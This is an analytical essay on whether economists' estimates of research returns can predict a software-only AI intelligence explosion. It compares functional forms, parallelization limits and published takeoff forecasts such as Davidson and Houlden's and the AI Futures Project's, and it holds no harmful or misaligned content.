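Those records, like nearly all the data behind λ, β and σ, would describe research that people directed, with only as much effort as people and existing chips could supply. Economists mostly apply such estimates to modest changes. For example, a finance ministry can use the elasticity of patents with respect to research spending to predict what a tax credit will do. Even the unusually effective British tax relief only doubled spending at the firms it reached. Ho and Whitfill point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the Jones equation was meant for an economy in which researchers and productivity grow by a few percent a year. Takeoff models apply it to an AI workforce that grows by orders of magnitude within a few years.

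### Two curves through the same data

Suppose a study finds that doubling research effort raises the rate of progress by 68 percent. A power function with λ = 3/4 fits this result, but so does a logarithmic function:

$$g = I^{0.75} \qquad \text{or} \qquad g = 1 + 0.984\,\ln I$$

Both equal 1 at today's effort. Between today's effort and twice that, they never differ by more than 3.5 percent.

| Research effort | Rate of progress, power function | Rate of progress, logarithmic function |
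|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.36 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| 10 | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 32 | 5.5 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |

With 10,000 times the effort, the predictions differ by a factor of 100. More data from the observed range would hardly help. If each measurement of the rate of progress has an error of 30 percent, an analyst would need about 300 measurements at the point where the curves differ most to tell them apart, even if the analyst knew both ends of the range exactly.

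*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 3/4 and a β of 2.4 to estimate how much faster technology would advance with a rapidly growing AI workforce. It also considers an alternative, credited to the economist Phil Trammell, in which the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers. A serious argument for this logarithmic curve is that an expanding workforce would split up the most divisible tasks first, leaving tasks that are harder to share for each further expansion.

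The choice of function can reverse a takeoff forecast. This happens, for example, when β is 1/2 and AI research effort rises in proportion to A. Under the power function, r is then 1.5, and the growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after a 10,000-fold gain in efficiency. Under the logarithmic function, the growth rate peaks at 20 percent above its starting value after a 2.7-fold gain, and falls to a tenth of its starting value after a 10,000-fold gain.

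### Stability over time

An elasticity can also change while effort stays within the old range. In *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019) followed US firms over three decades and let the effect of other firms' research vary over time. Spillovers were as large in the 2010s as in the mid-1980s. In the working-paper version, *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, spillovers appeared to increase during the 1995–2004 boom, and the ratio of society's return on extra research to the firm's own return rose from 3 to 4.

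This is encouraging for anyone who wants to reuse an old estimate, since firms changed how they do research a lot over those decades. But spillovers are a different quantity from λ and β, and they seem to have changed during the boom, which is probably the closest thing in the data to rapid automation.

At least one important elasticity in AI research already seems to be changing. Cunningham and colleagues take the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported, which they consider too high, and spread it over the 16 points that Anthropic's models had gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index since early 2025. The gain then averaged about 9 percent per point, and in their model progress sustains its own acceleration only if each point adds at least 15 percent. But they think the gain per point is rising. If it rose steadily from zero, the latest point added about twice the average,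 which is above the threshold. If the total gain was only twofold, even the latest point added less than 15 percent.

In the 1970s, Robert Lucas argued that a relation fitted to past data may change when people change how they make decisions, because the old decisions helped to produce it. This argument, known as the Lucas critique, applies to the λ of human research, which partly reflects rival companies keeping their results secret and so repeating each other's experiments. A lab running a million copies of one model could assign every topic centrally and share every result, so its λ may be different.

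That could make λ higher for AI researchers, but their similarity could make it lower. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) notes that copies of a model have highly correlated biases, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

### How many researchers can work at once

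The Jones equation sets no limit on how much parallel work can speed up research. If λ is 1/2, a trillion times as many researchers would immediately make progress a million times as fast. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many brilliant researchers couldn't make unlimited progress in five minutes, because experiments take time and some discoveries have to come after others.

An alternative from Trammell combines research input with the current level of software quality in a constant-elasticity formula, with an elasticity of substitution below 1. The quality of existing software therefore limits how much research can usefully happen at any moment. For instance, with equal weights and an elasticity of 1/2, multiplying today's number of researchers by a million would less than double effective research effort until the software improved.

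In his 2026 article, Trammell calls the missing input "parallelization technology", meaning whatever helps researchers divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. He thinks it has usually improved fast enough that the number of researchers limited research more than this technology did. If he is right, the historical data contain very little information about the ceiling, because research rarely reached it.

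Suppose, as a simplification, that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to A, while the ceiling on how many can usefully work at once rises as A^p. If p is at least 1, the ceiling rises at least as fast as the number of researchers, and the old condition for a takeoff, r > 1, still applies. If p is below 1, the ceiling limits a takeoff in the same way as a shortage of experiments, and growth keeps accelerating only if p × r exceeds 1. With an r of 1.4, p must be above about 0.71. If p × r equals 1, automation may raise the growth rate a lot, but growth then continues at a constant rate.

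So an r above 1 no longer guarantees an explosion driven by numbers alone, though an r below 1 still rules one out. More chips would only partly solve the problem, because they let a lab run more experiments at once but don't shorten a training run that consists of a long chain of steps.

There are no estimates of p. AI researchers may start with a large one-time advantage, because new copies begin with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs without training. To measure the ceiling, Trammell proposes choosing a problem, such as speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, and giving it to larger and larger groups of agents for a fixed period. The group size at which agents begin to duplicate each other's work would show where the ceiling is, and repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how fast the ceiling moves.

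Cunningham and colleagues report a related test by METR on NanoGPT. Agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human labor cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent of speedup, according to interviews with contributors, and its returns fell much more slowly. The agents' curve comes from a single run, and it doesn't show whether progress slowed because of limits on parallel work or because easy ideas ran out. Trammell therefore wants to vary the number of agents and keep the time fixed.

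### Smarter researchers as well as more of them

Most takeoff models increase the number of AI researchers, but AI systems also become more capable. In the Jones equation, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Karthik Tadepalli objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

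Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks that can't easily replace each other. AI can improve by doing a larger share of the tasks (capability) or by doing more work per unit of compute on tasks it can already do (efficiency). A takeoff requires both of these returns to exceed 1:

$$r_E = \frac{g_\nu}{g_R}, \qquad r_C = \frac{g_\alpha}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R}$$

Here g_ν is the growth rate of efficiency, g_α is the rate at which the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks, g_R is the growth rate of research effort, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks slow everything else down. If only capability improves, the lab must spread the same amount of AI labor over more tasks. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, similarly separates the share of tasks that AI performs from its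 productivity at them, and adds a third factor, the strength of bottlenecks.

Tadepalli estimates r_E at 1.07 (95 percent interval 0.45 to 2.52) and r_C at 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22). In 49 percent of simulations both exceed 1, but Tadepalli warns against treating that figure as the probability of a takeoff. Tadepalli calculates r_E by dividing efficiency growth of 0.92 a year by growth in staff alone, 0.86. Dividing instead by Ho and Whitfill's figure of 1.15 for growth in staff and compute together would lower r_E to 0.80.

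The capability estimate also depends on extrapolating to tasks longer than any in the data. Tadepalli assumes that the share of research work in tasks longer than T hours falls as T^(−k), and estimates k at 1.31 from 96 tasks that METR uses to measure time horizons. Those tasks take skilled people at most about 16 hours. If k is 1.31, tasks longer than 1,600 hours, or about nine months of full-time work, make up 0.2 percent of the work in tasks longer than 16 hours. If k is 0.52, the low end of Tadepalli's range, they make up 9 percent. An AI that could do every task shorter than nine months would have almost finished automating research in the first case but not in the second.

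Tadepalli also counts better-than-human skill at a task only as extra efficiency. A cruder model can allow for it directly. Suppose a 1 percent gain in software efficiency raises effective AI labor by b percent, because the AI researchers become smarter as well as cheaper to run. With compute fixed and a Cobb-Douglas combination of labor and compute, growth accelerates if

$$r\,(1-\gamma)\,b > 1$$

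where γ is compute's weight. (The growth ratio already includes whatever better software has done for experiments in the past.) If r is 0.96 and labor's weight is one third, b has to exceed 3.1. If software progress is really 10x a year, r is 2.0 and b only has to exceed 1.5.

Figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected allow a rough guess at b. A 1 percent gain in efficiency raises their measure of capability by about 6.5 percent, and each 1 percent gain in capability is worth as much as 0.15 to 0.3 percent more AI workers. So b is between 1 and 2 if models only get smarter, and between 2 and 3 if they also get cheaper to run at the same rate. That range covers most of the distance between the two thresholds. But Cunningham and colleagues warn that the 0.15 to 0.3 percent estimate is out of date and combines two studies of different tasks and models. Data on human research can't replace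 it, because nobody has found a way to make human researchers steadily smarter.

### Capability with fixed training compute

A software-only takeoff also assumes that better algorithms keep raising capability while training compute T stays the same. The usual calculation of software efficiency builds this in by setting capability C equal to A × T. Cunningham and colleagues offer an extreme alternative:

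$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

While A is below T, the two formulas are identical, so data from that period can't distinguish them. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until training compute grows. If T stays constant, capability stops growing at T².

A forecaster may not see the stall in advance. Suppose A passed T some years ago and labs increase training compute fourfold every year. Capability then grows 16-fold a year. An analyst who divides C by T will find that software efficiency is improving fourfold a year. Like the Transformer's growing advantage over LSTMs, this improvement would end when training compute stopped growing.

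A lab with a fixed stock of chips could still move compute from experiments to training. If final training runs use 10 percent of its research compute, T can rise tenfold and the ceiling on capability a hundredfold. But the lab could do this only once, and it would have no compute left for experiments.

Real algorithms probably depend on scale less sharply than this, and Cunningham and colleagues give a reason why even the measured dependence might not last. Labs had little reason to look for algorithms that make the most of small training runs, because they expected much more compute soon. If compute stopped growing, they would look for such algorithms, as academic labs already do to some extent. The Lucas critique therefore supports the case for a takeoff here, because the measured dependence came partly from decisions labs made while they were scaling up.

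The argument shows that research would change direction, but not that the new direction would be as productive. If small-scale algorithms offer smaller gains than the compute-dependent advances that Josephson described, a lab could redirect all its researchers to them and still make slower progress.

### What early automation could reveal

These breaks matter most late in a takeoff. At first, AI researchers may affect research much as hiring many more people would, particularly while human managers still choose projects and check results, so estimates from human research should be a reasonable guide to the first few doublings of effort. If those estimates imply returns too low for progress to start compounding, a software-only takeoff becomes less likely, because AI would have to become much more capable by other means, such as more chips.

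Automation will also extend the observed range of research effort. When effort has risen tenfold, the power function and the logarithmic function in the earlier example differ by a factor of 1.7. Even with errors of 30 percent before and after the increase, two or three such episodes would be enough to distinguish them. Forecasters therefore don't need to know today which curve is right at 10,000 times the effort, if the increase is gradual enough to measure along the way.

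Early data can also be misleadingly promising. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. The first 10 percent cut in that process's compute saves 5 percent of the total, but a tenfold improvement makes training only 1.8 times as efficient, and an unlimited improvement only doubles its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind because AI will be better at some parts of model development than others.

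The opposite mistake is to read too much into weak returns from today's AI researchers. If a takeoff depends on an ability that humans have never been able to scale up, such as inventing useful theory with very few experiments, those returns are poor evidence about models that have that ability. Each generation of models that fails to set off a takeoff is evidence against one, but only weak evidence about a next generation that differs in kind.

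### Conclusions that survive a different formula

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, drops the power function and lets the rate of improvement be any positive function of A, so that dA/dt = f(A). Growth eventually outpaces every exponential if f(A)/A rises without limit. For A to become infinite in a finite time, a stricter condition has to hold:

$$\int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)} < \infty$$

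With a power function, the two conditions always hold or fail together. But f(A) = A ln A satisfies only the first. The logarithmic rule in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the same result if the number of researchers is proportional to A.

The function A^1.001 satisfies both conditions, but when A is a million, A ln A is about 14 times as large. A^1.001 overtakes it only when A has almost 4,000 digits. No measurement could therefore settle whether the equation reaches infinity, and the answer has almost no bearing on a forecast for the next few years.

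Ord also shows that infinite growth is impossible if each round of improvement takes some minimum time. For example, if λ = 1/2, β = 1/4 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year, the Jones equation reaches infinity after 6.3 years. Suppose each round of research doubles efficiency and takes at least three months. The forecasts with and without this minimum are identical for the first 4.7 years, while efficiency rises 256-fold. With the minimum, efficiency then grows 16-fold a year, and by 6.3 years it has risen about 20,000-fold in total.

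The elasticity of dA/dt with respect to A still determines whether growth is currently speeding up, whatever the formula. Ord treats a measured elasticity above 1 as evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as evidence against it, but neither is conclusive, because the elasticity can change later. He recommends also tracking how the elasticity is changing and how quickly labs can complete a round of improvement. Growth could still be very fast without an explosion. Ord notes that if automation made research ten times as fast and did nothing else, each year would bring a decade of progress.

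## What takeoff forecasts take from these estimates

Takeoff forecasts usually combine a one-time speed-up of this kind with feedback that makes progress accelerate or slow down afterward. The fitted exponents mostly affect the feedback. Forecasters have to set most of the other inputs by judgment, and they also adjust the fitted values before using them.

### From a fitted value to a forecast

One of the simplest forecasts is Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for Forethought. It compares growth in software efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. For language models, it cites doubling times of about eight months for training efficiency and about four months for the efficiency of running models. The first figure leaves out post-training, and the second also reflects cheaper hardware and lower profit margins,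 so Eth and Davidson use the midpoint, six months. They conclude that software is probably improving faster than research effort is growing, which would put r above 1.

The six-month doubling time for efficiency is a judgment, and it can determine whether r is above or below 1. With Ho and Whitfill's figure of 1.15 for yearly growth in staff and compute together, r is 0.90 if efficiency doubles every eight months, 1.21 if it doubles every six, and 1.81 if it doubles every four.

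Davidson and Houlden's forecast, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, starts from an r of 1.4 for computer vision. This is the value that Erdil and colleagues fitted to a single average growth rate. Five adjustments then turn it into 1.2:

| Step | r afterward | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value for computer vision | 1.4 | Estimated, from one observation |
| Efficient training also makes models smarter | 2.8 | Judged, between evidence for factors of 1.7 and 2.5 |
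| Post-training improves models further | 4 | Judged |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 | Judged |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to exploit | 1.7 | Ratio of two measured doubling times, 9 and 16 months |
| Returns worsen by 2030 | 1.2 | Calculated from a judged distance to the limits of software |

The adjustments nearly triple r and then cut it by 70 percent, so it's mostly luck that the final value is close to the first. The cut for experiment compute alone can change the final value by a factor of two. Davidson and Houlden's model gives labor and compute equal weight. If the supply of useful experiments used to grow as fast as the number of researchers, holding that supply fixed would halve r from 4 to 2, and the remaining steps would bring it to about 0.8. But if only near-frontier experiments count, and labs never got more of those, no cut is necessary and r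 ends up at about 1.6. Davidson and Houlden chose a value in between.

The simulations draw r from a log-uniform distribution between 0.4 and 3.6, so progress accelerates at first in 58 percent of them. They also draw three inputs that nobody has fitted to data on automated research: the initial speed-up when AI takes over, the distance to the limits of software, and the effect of adding more researchers at once. The simulations give a probability of about 60 percent that more than three years of AI progress will fit into one year, and about 20 percent that more than ten years will.

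The fitted r contributes surprisingly little to these two figures. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has supplied half of recent progress, so fitting three years into one requires software to improve six times as fast as before. The initial speed-up ranges from 2x to 32x, again with equal chances for equal ratios. It therefore exceeds six in

$$\frac{\ln(32/6)}{\ln(32/2)} \approx 60\%$$

of simulations, which is enough even if progress never accelerates again. The full model gives 57 percent. For ten years in one, the initial speed-up alone gives 17 percent and the full model 18 percent. Feedback matters more for short bursts. The initial speed-up alone would fit three years of progress into four months in 21 percent of simulations, compared with 41 percent in the full model.

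The best-known results depend mainly on how much research would speed up at the moment of automation. Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing each researcher with 30 AI systems that think 30 times as fast. A survey of five researchers implied that this would make software progress about 10 times as fast, and a formula with a λ of 0.6 and equal weights for labor and compute gives 15 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 to be cautious. If labor's weight is one third, as Ho and Whitfill guess, the same formula gives 6.

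### Models with more feedback loops

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, let hardware and the rest of the economy improve too. Progress in one research sector helps the others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth can then explode even if no sector could produce explosive growth alone.

Suppose a 1 percent improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.8 percent, and a 1 percent improvement in hardware speeds up hardware research by 0.7 percent. The speed of research here means the absolute rate of improvement, so each sector needs more than 1 percent to accelerate by itself. Software falls short by 0.2 and hardware by 0.3, and the product of these shortfalls is 0.06. Suppose also that a 1 percent improvement in hardware speeds up software research by 0.4 percent, and a 1 percent improvement in software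 speeds up hardware research by 0.2 percent. The product of these two cross-effects is 0.08, which is more than 0.06, so the two sectors accelerate together.

In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. They calibrated the simulation to trends in AI progress but assumed the levels of automation. An r below 1 for software therefore doesn't rule out explosive growth, though growth that needs new chip factories would probably take longer. Cunningham and colleagues identify five more elasticities that a forecaster needs to model the economic loops, and they found little direct evidence on how much improvements in AI raise output.

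The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, focuses on the quality of researchers instead of their number. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines research effort as the number of experiments a lab can run multiplied by the lab's "research taste", meaning its skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Software efficiency then follows the Jones equation. Suppose research taste doubles m times whenever effective compute (training compute times software efficiency) doubles. Improvements in taste alone can then make progress accelerate if m is greater than β, so the ratio m/β takes the place of r.

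The economists' data provide no evidence about m, because they contain no researchers whose taste kept doubling. The AI Futures Project writes that only some of its parameters come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. The forecasters also adjust the model's output. In December 2025, Eli Lifland moved the model's median date for fully automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032. He also raised the probability of reaching superintelligence within three years of that milestone from 43 to 60 percent, partly because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research and production.

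METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) compares this model's 33 parameters with its own 8. Changing one of the 33, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, can move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

Since then, the AI Futures Project has relied less on time horizons and more on how much AI speeds up programmers. In a simple version of the new method, included in the project's August 2026 update, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that AI makes coding 2x as fast, that the excess over 1x doubles every five months, and that full automation corresponds to a 20x speed-up. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Starting from 1.04x, which Kokotajlo considers roughly the lowest plausible value today, would take 44 months, so the forecast date depends heavily on a productivity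 gain that no one has measured well.

### Fifteen percent per index point

Cunningham and colleagues don't try to forecast a whole takeoff. They ask whether AI's contribution to research is already large enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. Their condition is that the product of three elasticities exceeds 1. The first is r, which they set to 1 because software efficiency, staff and experiment compute have each roughly tripled every year:

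$$r = \frac{\ln 3}{\ln 3} = 1$$

The second is the response of capabilities to software efficiency, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimate that each increase of 1 in the natural logarithm of efficiency adds 6.5 points, so a tenfold gain adds about 15 points. The third is the extra research effort that each point makes possible. To bring the product to 1, it has to be at least

$$\frac{1}{1 \times 6.5} \approx 0.15$$

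or about 15 percent per point. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported comes to only about 9 percent, so the product is 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires.

Given the reported fourfold gain, this conclusion reverses if software progress exceeds about 7x a year, which is well within Ho's range of 2x to 50x. At Ho's best guess of 10x a year, r is ln 10/ln 3, or 2.1, and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, so 9 percent is enough.

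The next table shows the product for different inputs. Values above 1 mean self-sustaining acceleration.

| Productivity gain over 16 points | Software progress 3x a year | Software progress 10x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4x | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 4x, with researchers supplying one third of effort (Cobb-Douglas) | 0.19 | 0.39 |

The combination that exceeds 1 needs two doubtful inputs. One is the fourfold gain, which is probably an overestimate. Even if it is accurate, it covers only AI's effect on people's work, and research effort also includes experiments. With software progress at 10x a year, people's work would have to make up at least 85 percent of research effort for the product to reach 1.

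The other doubtful input is the 10x figure. If software progress has sped up recently, research effort has probably grown faster too, because labs now use far more AI labor. If effort grew 3.7x a year instead of 3x, the product would fall back to 1.

Software progress of 10x a year is also hard to reconcile with 6.5 index points per log unit. The AI Futures Project puts the index's current growth at 15 points a year, and Cunningham and colleagues cite growth in training compute of 4x to 5x a year. At 6.5 points per log unit, compute growth of 4.5x accounts for about 10 of the 15 points. The remaining 5 points correspond to software progress of only 2.2x a year. If software really improved 10x a year, each log unit of efficiency or compute added only about 3.9 points. The threshold is then 12 percent, and 9 percent again falls short. Both the 10x and the 6.5 could be right if training compute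 has hardly grown lately, but this is hard to check because public data since 2024 are scarce.

The case against self-sustaining acceleration is therefore somewhat stronger than the simple reversal suggests, at least over the whole period. It is weaker for the newest models, because the 9 percent is an average and the gain per point is probably rising.

### What wider error does

The inputs are very uncertain, but that isn't a reason to assume that a takeoff is unlikely, because making an estimate less certain doesn't lower it.

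Davidson and Houlden's simulations restrict r to between 0.4 and 3.6. To see the effect of larger errors, we can treat that range as a 90 percent interval and assume that r is lognormally distributed with a median of 1.2. The standard deviation of ln r is then ln 3/1.645, or 0.67, and the second column uses twice that value.

| | Range of 0.4 to 3.6 as a 90% interval | Twice the spread |
|---|---|---|
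| 90% interval | 0.4 to 3.6 | 0.13 to 10.8 |
| Chance that r exceeds 1 | 61% | 55% |
| Chance that r exceeds 3 | 9% | 25% |
| Chance that r is below 0.4 | 5% | 21% |

If we double the width of Davidson and Houlden's distribution for r on a log scale, the chance that progress accelerates (r above 1) falls only from 58 to 54 percent, but the chance that r exceeds 3 rises from 8 to 29 percent. Very low values of r also become much more likely. The shape of the distribution matters little.

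The upper tail matters because progress accelerates much sooner when r is high. If r is 1.2, efficiency has to rise about a million-fold before the pace of progress doubles, compared with 32-fold if r is 3. Both figures use Davidson and Houlden's median for the effect of extra researchers and ignore the limits of software. Someone planning for very fast takeoffs should therefore worry more when the data get worse, because high values of r become harder to rule out.

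More uncertainty moves the probability that r exceeds 1 toward one half, whether the starting estimate is above 1 or, as for skeptics, below it. Ho and Whitfill's lab data give an r of 0.32 with compute fixed. With a standard deviation of 0.67, the chance that the true value exceeds 1 is about 4 percent, but doubling the standard deviation raises it to 20 percent.

A skeptic who argues for slow progress has to give a reason to lower the median. One such reason is that past software gains depended on growing compute, which would bias existing estimates of r upward, as Chan and colleagues point out. A forecaster may also cut off the most extreme values, since an r of 10 would mean that doubling research effort eventually makes software a thousand times as efficient. But weak data alone don't justify the cutoff, which requires a view about what software can do.

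### Rough guides, experiments or observed acceleration

Forecasters disagree about how to use estimates this uncertain. Davidson and Houlden treat them as rough guides, calling their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and putting little faith in the specific numbers. The best argument for this approach, which the AI Futures Project also makes, is that anyone with a view about takeoff is already guessing at these quantities, and a model makes the guesses explicit so that other people can change them. We could work out how halving r for fixed compute would change Davidson and Houlden's forecast only because they published every step.

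Readers tend to remember the 60 percent and forget the guesses, and a fitted starting value can make a forecast look more empirical than it is. Davidson and Houlden reduce this problem by rounding their results to one significant figure and letting readers enter their own inputs, but readers still can't tell from the result that r barely affects it.

Ho and Whitfill would discount the existing estimates heavily and run experiments. They have a good case, because an experiment that changes one input at a time could separate λ from β and settle whether researchers can replace compute, which further analysis of the same few smooth series can't do. The experiments would also be cheap compared with what labs already spend on research.

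The most useful experiments need a lab's cooperation, and their results may arrive after AI has taken over much of the research. Results from small experiments would also have to be extrapolated to a much larger AI workforce. Until there are results, a forecaster who discounts the fitted values still needs some distribution for r, and a heavy discount makes that distribution wide, which is a good reason to start the experiments early.

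A third group relies on observed acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) revised its forecasts within days of METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR had estimated that progress was twice as fast and that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. The update took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast (2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74). Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 percent.

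All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless there is a deliberate slowdown. They define this as AI good enough that a company would rather have it alone than the best human researchers without AI. The advantage of their approach is that they can measure a speed-up without estimating λ, β or σ, because the observed speed-up already includes the effects of scarce compute, duplicated work and tasks that AI can't do.

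The measured speed-up is weaker evidence about what happens next. By the same calculation, METR's range of 1.3x to 3x for the overall acceleration implies that AI's contribution is between 1.2x and 2.4x. A one-time improvement in tools can also double the pace of research without starting a feedback loop that keeps raising it. To project the speed-up, a forecaster needs at least two measurements, and the earlier one is usually less reliable.

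Suppose AI made progress 1.2x as fast in May and 1.7x as fast in November. The excess over 1x grew from 0.2 to 0.7, or 3.5-fold, in six months. If it grew by the same factor over the next six months, the speed-up would reach about 3.5x by the following May. If the first figure were actually 1.4x, the same method would give about 2.2x.

Lifland and colleagues also filtered their model's simulations, keeping only those that matched the observation. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those simulations is February 2027, while their simpler extrapolations range from July 2027 to mid-2028. Filtering works well if the model is sound and its true parameters are unusual. But the model gave the observation a probability of less than 4 percent, so the model itself may be wrong, and the few simulations that matched may have done so for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues considered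 this possibility too, but reached no firm conclusion about what went wrong.

For the next year or so, observed acceleration is probably the best guide, because it requires the fewest assumptions. It is much weaker evidence about a software-only takeoff, since labs were adding chips and staff throughout the period METR studied. To predict what would happen without that growth, a forecaster needs r, the weight of compute and some idea of σ, however poor the estimates are.

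### Rules for using fitted values

Forecasters should report their results for each reasonable specification, because the choice of model often matters more than new data. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its median date for fully automated coding three to five years later, mainly because it changed how it modeled the automation of research. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. A reader who saw only one version would have missed most of the uncertainty. A useful report on r would at least show results with compute growing and with compute fixed, and for low and high estimates of software progress.

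Takeoff forecasts should also widen their intervals to include variation between settings, as the studies of firms suggest. Erdil and colleagues' central estimates of r for five kinds of software range from 0.83 for a chess engine to 3.5 for SAT solvers, and the standard deviation of their logarithms is 0.55. Sampling error may explain much of this spread, but five fits are too few to tell. Combining the spread with the error in the computer vision estimate gives a standard deviation of 0.64, almost the same as the 0.67 implied by treating Davidson and Houlden's range as a 90 percent interval. Their range therefore leaves almost no room for errors in their five adjustments. If each adjustment is typically off by a factor of 1.5, the standard deviation rises to 1.1, and the 90 percent interval for r runs from about 0.2 to 7.

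Whether progress accelerates and how quickly it does so need separate forecasts. Using a λ of 1.40, Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of progress would increase tenfold in about a year and a half after full automation, if r stayed at Ho and Whitfill's values and no other bottlenecks appeared. With the same r and a λ of 0.6, the value Davidson and Houlden use, a tenfold increase takes about three years. With a λ of 0.2, from the economists' meta-analysis, it takes almost nine. Progress accelerates in all three forecasts, and the evidence for acceleration is better than the evidence for any of the three timings.

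Finally, forecasters should test their models on years that they didn't use for fitting. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario with what happened and found that quantitative measures had progressed at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised to about 75 percent. By November, METR's assessment implied an AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. These results concern different measures, so they don't necessarily conflict, but they show why forecasters should choose their measures in advance. A single surprise is limited evidence against a model. If forecasters track ten independent quantities, there is about a one in three chance that at least one will fall in a range to which their model gave a 4 percent probability, even if the model is right.

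Grading a whole scenario mixes errors in the equation with errors in guessing how much labs would spend. To test the equation alone, an analyst could fit it to data through 2023, enter the research effort that labs actually used in later years, and compare its predictions with those of a constant rate of progress. This works only if effort growth changed, because otherwise the two predictions are the same. Suppose effort growth doubled from 1.15 to 2.3 a year, λ is 1/2, and software had been improving steadily at 3x a year. After one year, the Jones equation predicts a gain of 4.1x, while a constant rate predicts 3x. Current measures of software efficiency can't detect a difference that small. After two years, the predictions are 26x and 9x.
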